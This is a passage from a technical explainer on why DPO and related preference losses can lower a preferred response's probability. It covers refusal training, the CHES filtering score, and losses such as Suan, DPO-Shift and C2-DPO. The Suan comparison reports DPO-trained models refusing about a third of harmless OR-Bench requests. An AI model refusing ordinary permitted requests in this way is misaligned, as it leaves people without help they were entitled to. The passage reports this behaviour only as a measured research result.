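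Refusal rates dropped as they had on the full dataset even when Razin and colleagues trained on only the pairs of two refusals. The drop therefore didn't depend on the pairs of two non-refusals, in which the preferred response complies with an unsafe request. Breaking ties at random instead of with PairRM gave similar results, so PairRM's rankings weren't the cause either. Training with IPO instead of DPO also weakened refusals.

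### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues turned their theory of displacement into a number that a developer can compute for each pair before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write H⁺ for the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ for the same sum over the dispreferred response. Then

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

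A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. It also predicts more displacement, so the pairs to remove are those with high scores. The formula has the same form as the one for the rate at which DPO changes the preferred response's log-probability, but with the sign reversed and sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients.

Scoring a dataset takes one forward pass through the model and no training. The score depends on the model's embeddings, so a pair that is harmful for one model may not be for another.

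The raw score also depends heavily on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer dispreferred response usually raises the score. As an extreme case, suppose every hidden embedding in both responses is the same vector of length 1. If the preferred response has 10 tokens and the dispreferred one has 30, the score is 10 × 30 − 10² = 200. If the lengths are swapped, the score is 30 × 10 − 30² = −600, although the embeddings are just as similar. One of the lowest-scoring UltraFeedback pairs for Llama-3-8B contained a 508-token recipe and a 16-token non-answer.

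A developer who kept only low raw scores would thus mostly keep pairs in which the longer response won, and could teach the model to write longer answers. For filtering, Razin and colleagues divide each sum by the number of tokens in its response. With h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ as the resulting average embeddings, the length-normalised score is

CHES (length-normalised) = ⟨h̄⁺, h̄⁻⟩ − ‖h̄⁺‖²

In the extreme case above, this gives zero for both orders.

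### Does the score predict displacement?

Razin and colleagues tested the raw score on 5,000 randomly chosen UltraFeedback pairs. For each of OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, they ranked the pairs by score and took groups of 512 from the bottom, the 25th percentile, the middle, the 75th percentile and the top. They ran DPO three times on each group and measured how the log-probability of that group's preferred responses changed.

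In every model, groups with higher scores always had a worse change in the probability of their preferred responses. That probability rose in the lowest-scoring groups and fell a great deal in the highest-scoring ones. The score also worked on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, and with IPO.

Two simpler measures of similarity failed to identify the pairs that cause displacement. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which earlier researchers had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the end of the two responses. When Razin and colleagues grouped the pairs by either measure, the preferred responses gained probability in almost every group. Shared wording is therefore a poor guide to which pairs are risky. However, the test used the raw score, so differences in length may explain some of the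 score's success.

### Four ways of training on refusals

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with three alternatives. The first added a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards raising the preferred response's probability. The second replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, whose responses were written by a variety of models. Each pair had one response that people had labelled a refusal and one they had labelled a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

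| Training condition | Refusal rate | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Fell sharply | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| Original pairs with a supervised term | Did not fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| Gold pairs | Did not fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | Rose by more than with the supervised term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

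Filtering did not stop displacement, yet the models refused more often, so much of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. This is probably because pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high scores, so the filter tended to keep pairs with one of each. In those pairs, lowering the probability of the dispreferred response means lowering the probability of compliance. Judged by log-probabilities alone, the supervised term would have looked better than filtering, although it raised refusals less.

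In this experiment, the score mostly recovered a distinction already in the judge's labels. A developer with such labels could instead drop the pairs whose responses share a label. The score would be more useful for data without such labels, but nobody has tested it as thoroughly there.

The benefit also required discarding most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more, refusal rates fell again, as with the full dataset. Five per cent of the training set is only about 18 pairs, fewer than the batch size of 32, so some of the protection may come from training less. Less training alone wouldn't make the models refuse more than before, though. A run on 18 randomly chosen pairs would help separate the effect of less training from the effect of how the pairs were chosen.

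Throwing away 85% or more of the data does little harm when the goal is a single behaviour that the model mostly has already. It could do much more harm in general training, where the model learns different subjects and skills from different pairs. A strict filter might also remove the subtle comparisons needed to train a capable model, such as between two good proofs, one of which contains an error. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES score helps with general instruction-following. Sampling more responses per prompt until the model produces both a refusal and a non-refusal would keep more prompts, but it takes more compute and may rarely succeed on prompts the model almost always refuses.

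The experiment also covers only two fairly small models, and the same judge model labelled the training pairs and measured the results. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which may have made the damage worse. Refusal rates on unsafe prompts don't measure whether filtering made the models refuse harmless requests. Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO generally weakens safety, but the same risk is likely wherever a model already behaves well on most prompts and developers keep training it on pairs of its own responses.

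### Learning from the gap in quality

If similar pairs are risky, developers could build pairs with a clearer difference instead of filtering out the similar ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the gap in quality between the two responses, or delta, can improve a model even when both responses are worse than what the model already writes.

Their simplest experiment used the number of bold headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two instead raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings barely changed the number.

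DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two had taught the model to add headings, and it produced far more than three. The freedom in the loss that lets probability move to harmful answers can thus also let a model surpass its training data, if the preferred responses really are better than the rejected ones.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. Its developers had collected responses from strong models and had GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but, without using a judge, took every preferred response from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and every dispreferred response from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training the same 8-billion-parameter model on these weak pairs raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

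Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets from all possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the average quality gap between paired responses up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training a model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse than before. In both cases, the preferred and dispreferred responses all became less probable. Geng and colleagues suggest that both responses were much better than what the model could write, so training made good behaviour less likely. If so, this is a case of harmful displacement in general training that involves no refusals.

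A quality gap can have many sources, and in *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find which ones matter for mathematical reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on four kinds of pairs for the same 3,500 problems, covering every combination of right and wrong final answers. All four kinds raised the model's accuracy, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

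The quality of the reasoning seemed to matter more. When Lee and colleagues had another model rate each solution, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in rating matched or beat training on all 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before. Discarding about 70% of the data did not hurt performance here, so heavy filtering looks less wasteful than the refusal experiment alone would suggest. But this filter selected pairs for their difference in quality, while the CHES score measures how similarly a model represents the two responses, so a pair can do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

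A large gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses is not enough to make preference pairs useful. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, fell by 1.3 points after training on pairs in which the chosen response came from a 7-billion-parameter search model and the rejected one from a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family. The paper suggests that the two search models had been trained on tasks of different difficulty, so their responses differed in more than quality.

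### Choosing the dispreferred response

When developers use preference training to make a student model imitate a stronger teacher, they often use the teacher's response as the preferred one and the student's own failure as the dispreferred one. Cai, Zhu and colleagues tested this choice on programming problems in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026). They first trained Qwen2.5 students of 7 to 72 billion parameters to imitate correct GPT-4o solutions. They then ran DPO on new problems, always preferring a correct GPT-4o solution to one that failed at least one test, and varied only the source of the failed solutions.

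In all 18 combinations tested, training on a smaller model's failures produced a better student than training on the student's own failures. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the share of solutions that worked rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the proportion of failures taken from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0% to 100%. Failures from smaller models were also better for training on mathematics problems.

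Cai and colleagues traced part of the advantage to how likely the failures were under the reference model. They sampled eight failures per problem from one source and chose among them by likelihood, while keeping length and the share of tests passed nearly the same. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, choosing unlikely failures gave 63.1% and choosing likely ones gave 61.9%. They argue that a likely failure is often a near miss that shares most of its features with the correct solution, which leaves DPO less to contrast.

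The failed solutions still had to resemble code to help much. Random text of the same length helped little more than further supervised training on the correct solutions, except in the smallest student model, which gained somewhat. Failed solutions to other problems worked better than random text, as did failed solutions with their code tokens shuffled.

These results seem to conflict with the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland expect to be worst when the dispreferred response is already unlikely. Both can hold if a pair can concentrate the model's predictions and still teach it something useful. Cai and colleagues measured how many problems the student solved and found that likelihood curves during training did not explain which source of failures worked best. Good pairs may therefore help for reasons other than reducing displacement.

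The dispreferred response also determines which mistake DPO trains against. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of AI counsellors, used three training sets with the same preferred responses. The dispreferred responses gave in to the client in one set, confronted the client in another, and were an even mix of both in the third. In refusal training, the mistake is clear when the dispreferred response complies with the request, but when both responses are refusals, it depends on why the ranking model scored one lower.

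Some developers now build this kind of contrast into their data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of making safety pairs. The first pairs a preferred, human-written refusal with the model's ordinary response. The second, which the developers adopted, adds an instruction that makes the model write the preferred refusal itself. This gives every pair a refusal the model can plausibly produce, but the contrast is clear only if the dispreferred response isn't also a refusal.

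According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses per prompt and paired the one a judge scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that choosing pairs with a large quality gap would not just reward length.

### Suan, a loss designed for safety training

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, changed the loss instead of the data. They argue that DPO's behaviour in practice depends on its gradient, and that its derivation is a poor guide because developers usually stop training long before the policy reaches the theoretical optimum. They also argue that DPO's comparison with the reference model is a weak substitute for the KL penalty in RLHF, and so allows the preferred response to lose a lot of probability.

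Their loss has two parts:

L = −log σ( log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) + τ ) + β × [ R(y⁺) + R(y⁻) ]

R(y) = log cosh( ½ log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] )

The first part uses the margin itself, not the margin relative to the reference model. DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, whereas Suan's initial weight depends on how the model already ranks the two responses. With the paper's setting of τ = 1, a pair with a margin of 2 starts with a weight of about 0.05 and one with a margin of −2 starts with about 0.73, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

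The second part keeps both responses near their original probabilities. R is zero when a response's probability hasn't changed and grows as the probability rises or falls. The slope of R never exceeds ½, so this part can't overwhelm the first.

The effect on displacement follows from the incentives introduced in the previous section. If both responses have become far less likely than under the reference model, and β is 0.1, as in the main experiments, the second part adds nearly 0.05 to the incentive to raise the preferred response's probability and subtracts nearly 0.05 from the incentive to lower the dispreferred one's. When the pair's weight in the first part is 0.1, the incentives are therefore about 0.15 and 0.05, a ratio of 3, whereas the ratio in DPO is always 1. When the weight falls to 0.05, there is almost no incentive left to lower the dispreferred response's probability.

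Cherednichenko and Klypa compared Suan with three other losses on eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. One of these losses, SafeDPO, uses safety labels to reverse pairs that prefer an unsafe response to a safe one and to drop pairs in which both responses are unsafe. They first fine-tuned each model on general instructions, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 27,000 pairs with a safety label for each response. The table gives averages over the eight models. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that sound unsafe.

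| Method | Unsafe prompts answered (SORRY-Bench) | Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness on Arena-Hard prompts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.3% | 1.9% | 3.72 |
| DPO | 4.1% | 31.7% | 3.36 |
| IPO | 29.9% | 4.0% | 3.55 |
| SafeDPO | 4.3% | 20.6% | 2.01 |
| Suan | 10.1% | 4.0% | 3.88 |

DPO made these models refuse harmless requests, whereas in Razin and colleagues' experiment it weakened refusals. The data probably explains the difference. These models initially answered many unsafe prompts, and their preference pairs came from a dataset with safety labels, while most pairs in the earlier experiment contrasted two refusals.

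Suan balances safety and helpfulness better than DPO, but it does not make models safer. All eight models answered more unsafe SORRY-Bench prompts after Suan than after DPO, but they refused far fewer harmless prompts and gave more helpful answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa also tracked the likelihood of preferred responses in Gemma-2, which fell markedly under DPO and SafeDPO. Suan largely prevented this decline.

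The comparison may favour Suan, however. The researchers tuned its settings on Llama-3.1-8B using three of the benchmarks they later reported results on, but used the other methods' published defaults. When they varied beta on the same model, Suan still refused fewer harmless requests and gave more helpful answers than DPO and SafeDPO at every value they tried. They don't describe a similar comparison of learning rates. All methods trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. This rate is 20 times the one in *Rolling With Resistance*, which trained adapters of the same rank with DPO. If it was too high for DPO, a lower rate might have reduced DPO's excessive refusals without changing the loss.

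## Changing the loss to protect the preferred response

Suan is one of many losses designed to keep the preferred response from losing probability. A loss affects a training step only through its two incentives, so they all work by changing the incentive ratio, which DPO fixes at 1. They differ in how far they raise the ratio and whether it stays raised throughout training.

They can be compared on the example pair from the discussion of the disentanglement band, where the preferred response's gradient has norm 1, the dispreferred one's has norm 2, and the gradient cosine is 0.8. A ratio between 1.6 and 2.5 raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the dispreferred one's. Below that range both lose probability, and above it both gain.

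Δ⁺ is the change in the preferred response's log-probability since training began, log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ], and Δ⁻ is the same change for the dispreferred response. The DPO loss is then −log σ( β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) ). Its incentives to raise Δ⁺ and to lower Δ⁻ both equal βs, where s is the pair's weight, which shrinks as the relative margin grows.

### Adding a supervised term

The simplest remedy is to keep doing supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response during preference training:

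L = −log σ( β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) ) − λ log π(y⁺ | x)

Two methods from 2024 introduced versions of this. Xu and colleagues proposed contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) for machine translation. It uses the margin itself instead of the relative margin, so it needs no reference model. Pang and colleagues added a supervised term to DPO in iterative reasoning preference optimisation. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron also used a supervised term, to preserve the format of answers and stop the preferred response's probability from dropping.

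The incentives are βs + λ for the preferred response and βs for the dispreferred one, which gives a ratio of 1 + λ/(βs). The supervised part, λ, stays constant while DPO's part, βs, shrinks, so the ratio rises throughout training. The table follows the example pair with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, assuming the gradients stay the same.

| Relative margin | Pair's weight s | Incentive ratio | Preferred response (rate × 1,000) | Dispreferred response (rate × 1,000) |
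|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −20 | −104 |
| 22 | 0.1 | 2 | +4 | −8 |
| 29 | 0.05 | 3 | +7 | +4 |
| 34 | 0.033 | 4 | +8 | +8 |

At first the term is too weak, and both responses lose probability. The ratio is inside the band only while the relative margin is between about 16 and 26. Above that range the term is too strong, and both responses gain probability. At a relative margin of 34 they gain it at the same rate, so the margin stops growing and the model is in effect learning to imitate both responses.

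A larger λ doesn't solve this. With a λ of 0.05, the ratio would be 2 from the first step but would leave the band at a relative margin of only 7.

Chen and colleagues observed the late stage in practice when they trained Pythia models with CPO. CPO still scored higher than DPO on Pythia-2.8B, averaging 29.2 over four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 26.9 for DPO.

### DPO-Positive

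The drift in the ratio comes from adding the supervised term outside the sigmoid, where the pair's weight doesn't scale it. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts its correction inside:

L = −log σ( β[ Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ max(0, −Δ⁺) ] )

The extra term is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and it grows as the response's probability falls further below that level. The incentive ratio is therefore 1 + λ when the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model, and 1 when it is more likely.

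Suppose λ is 1 for the example pair. The first DPO step lowers the preferred response's probability, which switches the penalty on and raises the ratio to 2. The probability then recovers, the penalty switches off, and the probability starts to fall again, so it hovers around its reference value. Over this cycle, the dispreferred response falls at an average rate of about 1.4 per unit of incentive, compared with 2.4 under DPO. A larger λ makes each recovery faster but does not change this average.

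DPO-Positive penalises the model when the probability of a preferred response falls below its value under the reference model, but does little to raise the probability above that value. This design is sensible if the aim is only to prevent such a fall. However, each training step averages over many pairs, and a large penalty weight λ lets the few pairs below their reference value dominate the step.

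### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weakened the push against the dispreferred response instead of strengthening the push for the preferred one. They multiply the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a number f slightly below 1:

L = −log σ( β(Δ⁺ − f Δ⁻) )

The incentive ratio is 1/f and changes only if the developer changes f during training. With an f of 0.5, the incentives are 1 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the dispreferred one, a ratio of 2. The example pair then moves as intended, with the preferred response rising at a rate of 0.2 and the dispreferred one falling at 0.4. The margin therefore grows at 0.6, a third of the rate under DPO.

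Yang and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general by comparing one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same model. The gain in the preferred response's log-probability is proportional to (1 − f) times the inner product of the preferred and dispreferred gradients. The change in a smoothed measure of ranking accuracy is proportional to (1 − f) times a different quantity, the same inner product minus the squared norm of the dispreferred gradient, and this quantity is usually negative.

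They checked the signs of both quantities on UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so DPO-Shift would help the preferred response on most of them. The second quantity was negative for 81.7%, so most pairs would lose some margin. On the remaining 18% or so, a DPO step on the pair alone would make the dispreferred response more likely.

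The method had a large effect on likelihood even with f very close to 1. At f = 0.99, the log-probabilities of preferred responses were visibly higher overall, with almost no loss of ranking accuracy. At f = 0.95, perplexity on the test set's preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so the typical token had a probability of about 22% instead of 5%.

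The loss suggests why a ratio of 1.05 can have such a large effect even though the example pair needs at least 1.6. An equal fall in both log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged, but raises the loss when f is 0.95. With that f and a beta of 0.1, the number inside the sigmoid drops by 1 if both responses lose 200 in log-probability.

By the same reasoning, an f above 1 should cause problems, because the loss would fall if the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fell together. Yang and colleagues tried an f of 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

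Their MT-Bench results, with GPT-4o as the judge, are much less striking than the change in perplexity:

| f | Incentive ratio | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Yang and colleagues tested ten fixed values of f and six schedules in which f rose or fell during training. Seven of the 16 settings beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen. The best Qwen score, 7.04, came from a schedule that raised f from 0.95 to 1. MT-Bench separates similar models poorly, so the best score from 16 settings is weak evidence of an improvement. The harm from a low f is clearer, because scores fell on both models as f approached 0.5.

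Yang and colleagues also had a Llama 3.3 model compare DPO-Shift's answers with DPO's, and DPO-Shift won consistently when f was close to 1. But they gave the judge the dataset's reference answer and had it consider how close each answer came to that reference, which favours a method that keeps the reference answer likely.

### C2-DPO

*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) explicitly penalises a joint fall in the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, which DPO-Shift penalises only indirectly. The idea came from a new derivation of the DPO loss.

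Asadi and colleagues start from the RLHF objective but apply the KL penalty only to responses in the dataset. The usual derivation then gives exactly the same DPO loss. Unlike a real KL divergence, however, the restricted penalty can be negative. For each response it adds π log(π/π_ref), which is lowest when π is π_ref/e, or about 37% of the reference probability. Lowering the probability of both responses can therefore improve the objective. They proved that at the optimum, every response in the data has at most 37% of its reference probability unless its reward exceeds that of every response outside the data. With only two responses per prompt, few would meet that condition.

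This result doesn't mean that DPO must lower both probabilities. The ordinary RLHF objective leads to the same loss, and its optimum has no such property. The derivation shows instead that the loss can't tell the two objectives apart, so a further condition has to come from somewhere else. C2-DPO supplies one by limiting how much the combined probability of the pair may change. In its logarithmic version the loss is

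L = −log σ( β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) ) + λ(Δ⁺ + Δ⁻)²

The added term is zero when the preferred response gains as much log-probability as the dispreferred one loses. It grows quickly when both fall or both rise. Its derivative gives the incentives βs − 2λ(Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) for the preferred response and βs + 2λ(Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) for the dispreferred one, so the ratio is

[ βs − 2λ(Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) ] / [ βs + 2λ(Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) ]

The ratio starts at 1, as in DPO, and both responses in the example pair begin to fall in probability. As their combined log-probability drops, the preferred response's incentive grows and the dispreferred one's shrinks, until the ratio enters the band. If the combined log-probability drops too far, the dispreferred response's incentive changes sign, and the loss pushes both responses up. With the paper's λ of 0.0002 and a beta of 0.1, this happens to a pair whose weight has shrunk to 0.05 once Δ⁺ + Δ⁻ falls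 below −12.5.

Taken literally, the logarithmic constraint requires the preferred response to gain 15 in log-probability when the dispreferred one loses 15. A pair therefore still incurs a penalty when the preferred response's log-probability stays the same and only the dispreferred one's falls, which many would call ideal.

Asadi and colleagues therefore also tried keeping the sum of the two ordinary probabilities constant. Under that constraint, the preferred response can gain at most the probability that the dispreferred one started with. If the preferred response starts with a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one with −42, the preferred response can become at most 14% more likely.

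They trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback with both constraints, each with a squared and an absolute penalty, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the results with DPO's on 200 test prompts. All four variants won more often than DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best. The logarithmic variants also had higher MT-Bench scores than DPO and three other losses meant to prevent displacement, including DPO-Positive. C2-DPO also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model and on summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J. The method's developers made all these comparisons. The journal version, by Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026), makes the same argument and describes the gains as practical improvements over DPO.

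### Losses that treat the two responses separately

The methods so far all put both responses into one sigmoid, so the gradient for each response depends on how much the other's probability has changed. Another family of losses gives each response its own term.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, can learn from single responses labelled good or bad, without pairs. In the simplified form that Chen and colleagues analyse, its loss for a pair is

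L = λ⁺ σ(−Δ⁺) + λ⁻ σ(Δ⁻)

The incentives are λ⁺σ′(Δ⁺) and λ⁻σ′(Δ⁻), where σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is the slope of the sigmoid. The sigmoid is steepest at zero and flattens in both directions, so a response whose probability has moved far from its starting value has little further influence on training.

Direct imitation learning (DIL), which Xiao and colleagues derived from the theory of imitation learning in 2025, has several versions. One of them, DIL-BCE, treats the task as classifying each response as preferred or not:

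L = log(1 + exp(−Δ⁺)) + log(1 + exp(Δ⁻))

Its incentives are σ(−Δ⁺) for the preferred response, which grows as that response loses probability, and σ(Δ⁻) for the dispreferred response, which shrinks as that response loses probability.

Both losses start with a ratio of 1 if KTO's two weights are equal, so both responses in the example pair lose probability at first. If the gradients stay fixed, the preferred response's fall is brief. It loses about 10% of its probability under DIL-BCE, and about a quarter under KTO, before the ratio reaches 1.6 and the response starts to recover.

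DIL-BCE also corrects the ratio at the top of the band. There, the dispreferred response stops falling, so its incentive stops shrinking, while the preferred response keeps rising, which reduces its own incentive and brings the ratio back down. DDRO, a related loss, lacks this correction because its incentive for the preferred response is always 1. This may be why Chen and colleagues found that DIL-BCE stayed near the middle of the band, whereas DDRO left it on Pythia-2.8B.

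The losses differ more when a pair has already undergone a large displacement, for instance through training on other pairs. The table applies them to the worked example from the first section, where the log-probability of the preferred response had fallen by 5 and that of the dispreferred response by 15. Beta is 0.1 in the losses that use it, and the gradients are for the example pair.

| Loss and setting | Ratio at the start | Ratio after the displacement | Next step after the displacement |
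|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | Both fall |
| Supervised term, λ = 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Both fall |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 1 | 2 | Preferred rises, dispreferred falls |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Preferred rises, dispreferred falls |
| C2-DPO, λ = 0.0002 | 1 | 1.8 | Preferred rises, dispreferred falls |
| KTO, equal weights | 1 | About 22,000 | Both rise, very slowly |
| DIL-BCE | 1 | About 3 million | Both rise |

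The last two ratios are so high because these formulas have no beta, so a fall of 15 in log-probability removes almost all the incentive to lower the dispreferred response's probability further. KTO's incentive to raise the preferred response's probability has also dropped to less than 3% of its initial value, so KTO would do little to restore it, whereas DIL-BCE's incentive to do so would be almost at full strength.

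Chen and colleagues did not train any models with KTO. With DIL-BCE, Pythia-2.8B averaged 28.3 on the four tests, between DPO's 26.9 and CPO's 29.2. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.7 on six tests with DIL-BCE and 44.8 with DPO. In these experiments, separate terms kept likelihoods steadier but did not consistently improve test scores.

### Reward calibration

Every loss described above needs a setting that suits the gradients, which vary between pairs and over time. Chen and colleagues' reward calibration, from April 2026, measures the gradients during training and adjusts the incentives to match. It works with any loss built from the two log-probabilities.

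Its target is the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, which is the ratio ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖. This is the point farthest from both edges, so it leaves the most room for noise. At each step the method does the following:

1. Compute the two log-probabilities and, from the chosen loss, the incentives w⁺ and w⁻.
2. Estimate the gradient norms ‖g⁺‖ and ‖g⁻‖.
3. Divide the target ratio ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖ by the current ratio w⁺/w⁻ and take the square root. Call the result α.
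4. Multiply the preferred response's gradient by α and divide the dispreferred response's gradient by α, leaving the value of the loss unchanged.
5. Update the model as usual.

For the example pair under DPO, the target ratio is 2 and the current ratio is 1, so α is about 1.41. The incentives change from 1 each to 1.41 for the preferred response and 0.71 for the dispreferred one. The preferred response now rises at a rate of 0.28 instead of falling at 0.6, and the dispreferred one falls at 0.57 instead of 2.4. The margin grows at less than half its rate under DPO. It would grow even more slowly for nearly identical responses, since at the target ratio both rates are proportional to 1 − ρ.

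Calculating full gradient norms for both responses would take a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues estimate them from the model's output layer, or from the last adapter layers when training only adapters. They also smooth the estimates over many steps and limit the correction to keep the ratio inside the band. On Mistral-7B, this added about 3% to training time on average, and on Pythia-410M, for which they updated all the weights, it added 18%.

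With calibration, the likelihood of the preferred response usually held up for more of the training run, as intended. The effect on test scores was much less consistent. The table shows average scores without and with calibration after one pass through UltraFeedback. The Pythia averages cover four tests, and the others cover six.

| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
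| DPO | 26.91 → 28.77 | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |
| CPO | 29.17 → 29.53 | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 28.30 → 28.72 | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 |
| DDRO | 29.63 → 28.28 | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is misleading. The uncalibrated model scored close to chance on both ARC (22.7%, on science questions that mostly have four options) and MMLU-Pro (11.7%, on questions with up to ten). Calibration brought the average to 36.44, but Chen and colleagues' baseline, apparently the model before preference training, already had 36.13. Ordinary DPO reached 36.84 when they trained for two passes instead of one, and calibration then added only 0.09.

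A fault in that DPO run or in its evaluation seems at least as likely an explanation as displacement. The run's scores on ARC, MMLU-Pro and BBH match those of the uncalibrated DDRO run to two decimal places. The DDRO model had clearly collapsed, scoring zero on both mathematics tests, but the DPO model solved 37.6% of the problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, about as many as the models that had not collapsed. It is hard to see how displacement could damage multiple-choice answers so completely and leave the arithmetic intact, or how a second pass could undo the damage.

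The gain of 0.48 on Qwen2.5-7B is a better guide to what calibration adds to a DPO run that already works, but it is small compared with the standard errors of most individual tests. Pythia-2.8B benefited more, with a calibrated DPO model winning about 71% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the baseline, as judged by DeepSeek V3.2. Chen and colleagues trained this model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, hundreds of times higher than for the two larger models, so calibration may help most when training is aggressive enough to cause large shifts in probability.

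### Is a more likely preferred response a better result?

All these methods rest on the assumption that protecting the preferred response's probability is worthwhile. Shi and colleagues tested that assumption by training two Cohere models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss that stops widening the margin once it reaches a set size. They tried six settings for each loss and tracked the likelihood of held-out preferred responses during training. At regular intervals, the models answered 433 varied prompts, and a reward model compared their answers with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

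Models that gave the preferred responses a higher likelihood did not reliably write better answers. For both model sizes, a curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. A larger gap between the preferred and dispreferred likelihoods did not guarantee better answers either. DPO and IPO runs with very large gaps got worse after about 1,000 steps. Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimisation.

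Their explanation is that a high likelihood reflects memorisation. A high likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, and a slightly lower one with more varied output and better answers to new prompts. The preferred response is one good answer among many, and a model that puts more probability on its exact wording has less left for the others.

Other results in this section support the same conclusion. In DPO-Shift, the lowest f produced the highest probability for preferred responses but the worst MT-Bench scores. An f of 0.95 cut perplexity on preferred responses by three quarters but did not improve either model's MT-Bench score. DDRO had the highest uncalibrated score on Pythia-2.8B even though it had left the band, and calibration lowered that score by 1.35 points. Asadi and colleagues wrote in an early version of their paper that the best models usually came from raising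 the probability of some answers outside the data.

Despite this objection, there is still good reason to stop the preferred response's likelihood from falling too far. Shi and colleagues found that likelihood can be too high, but did not show that it can fall indefinitely without harm. They identified two signs that it has fallen too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens at each point in a response. One is a drop in the entropy of these tokens, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them. While the preferred response is losing probability, rising entropy means that its tokens are still the most likely but by a smaller margin, whereas falling entropy means that other tokens have overtaken them and are widening their lead. The other sign is a drop in the ten tokens' total probability, which makes the output more random and can cause the model to switch languages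 mid-answer.

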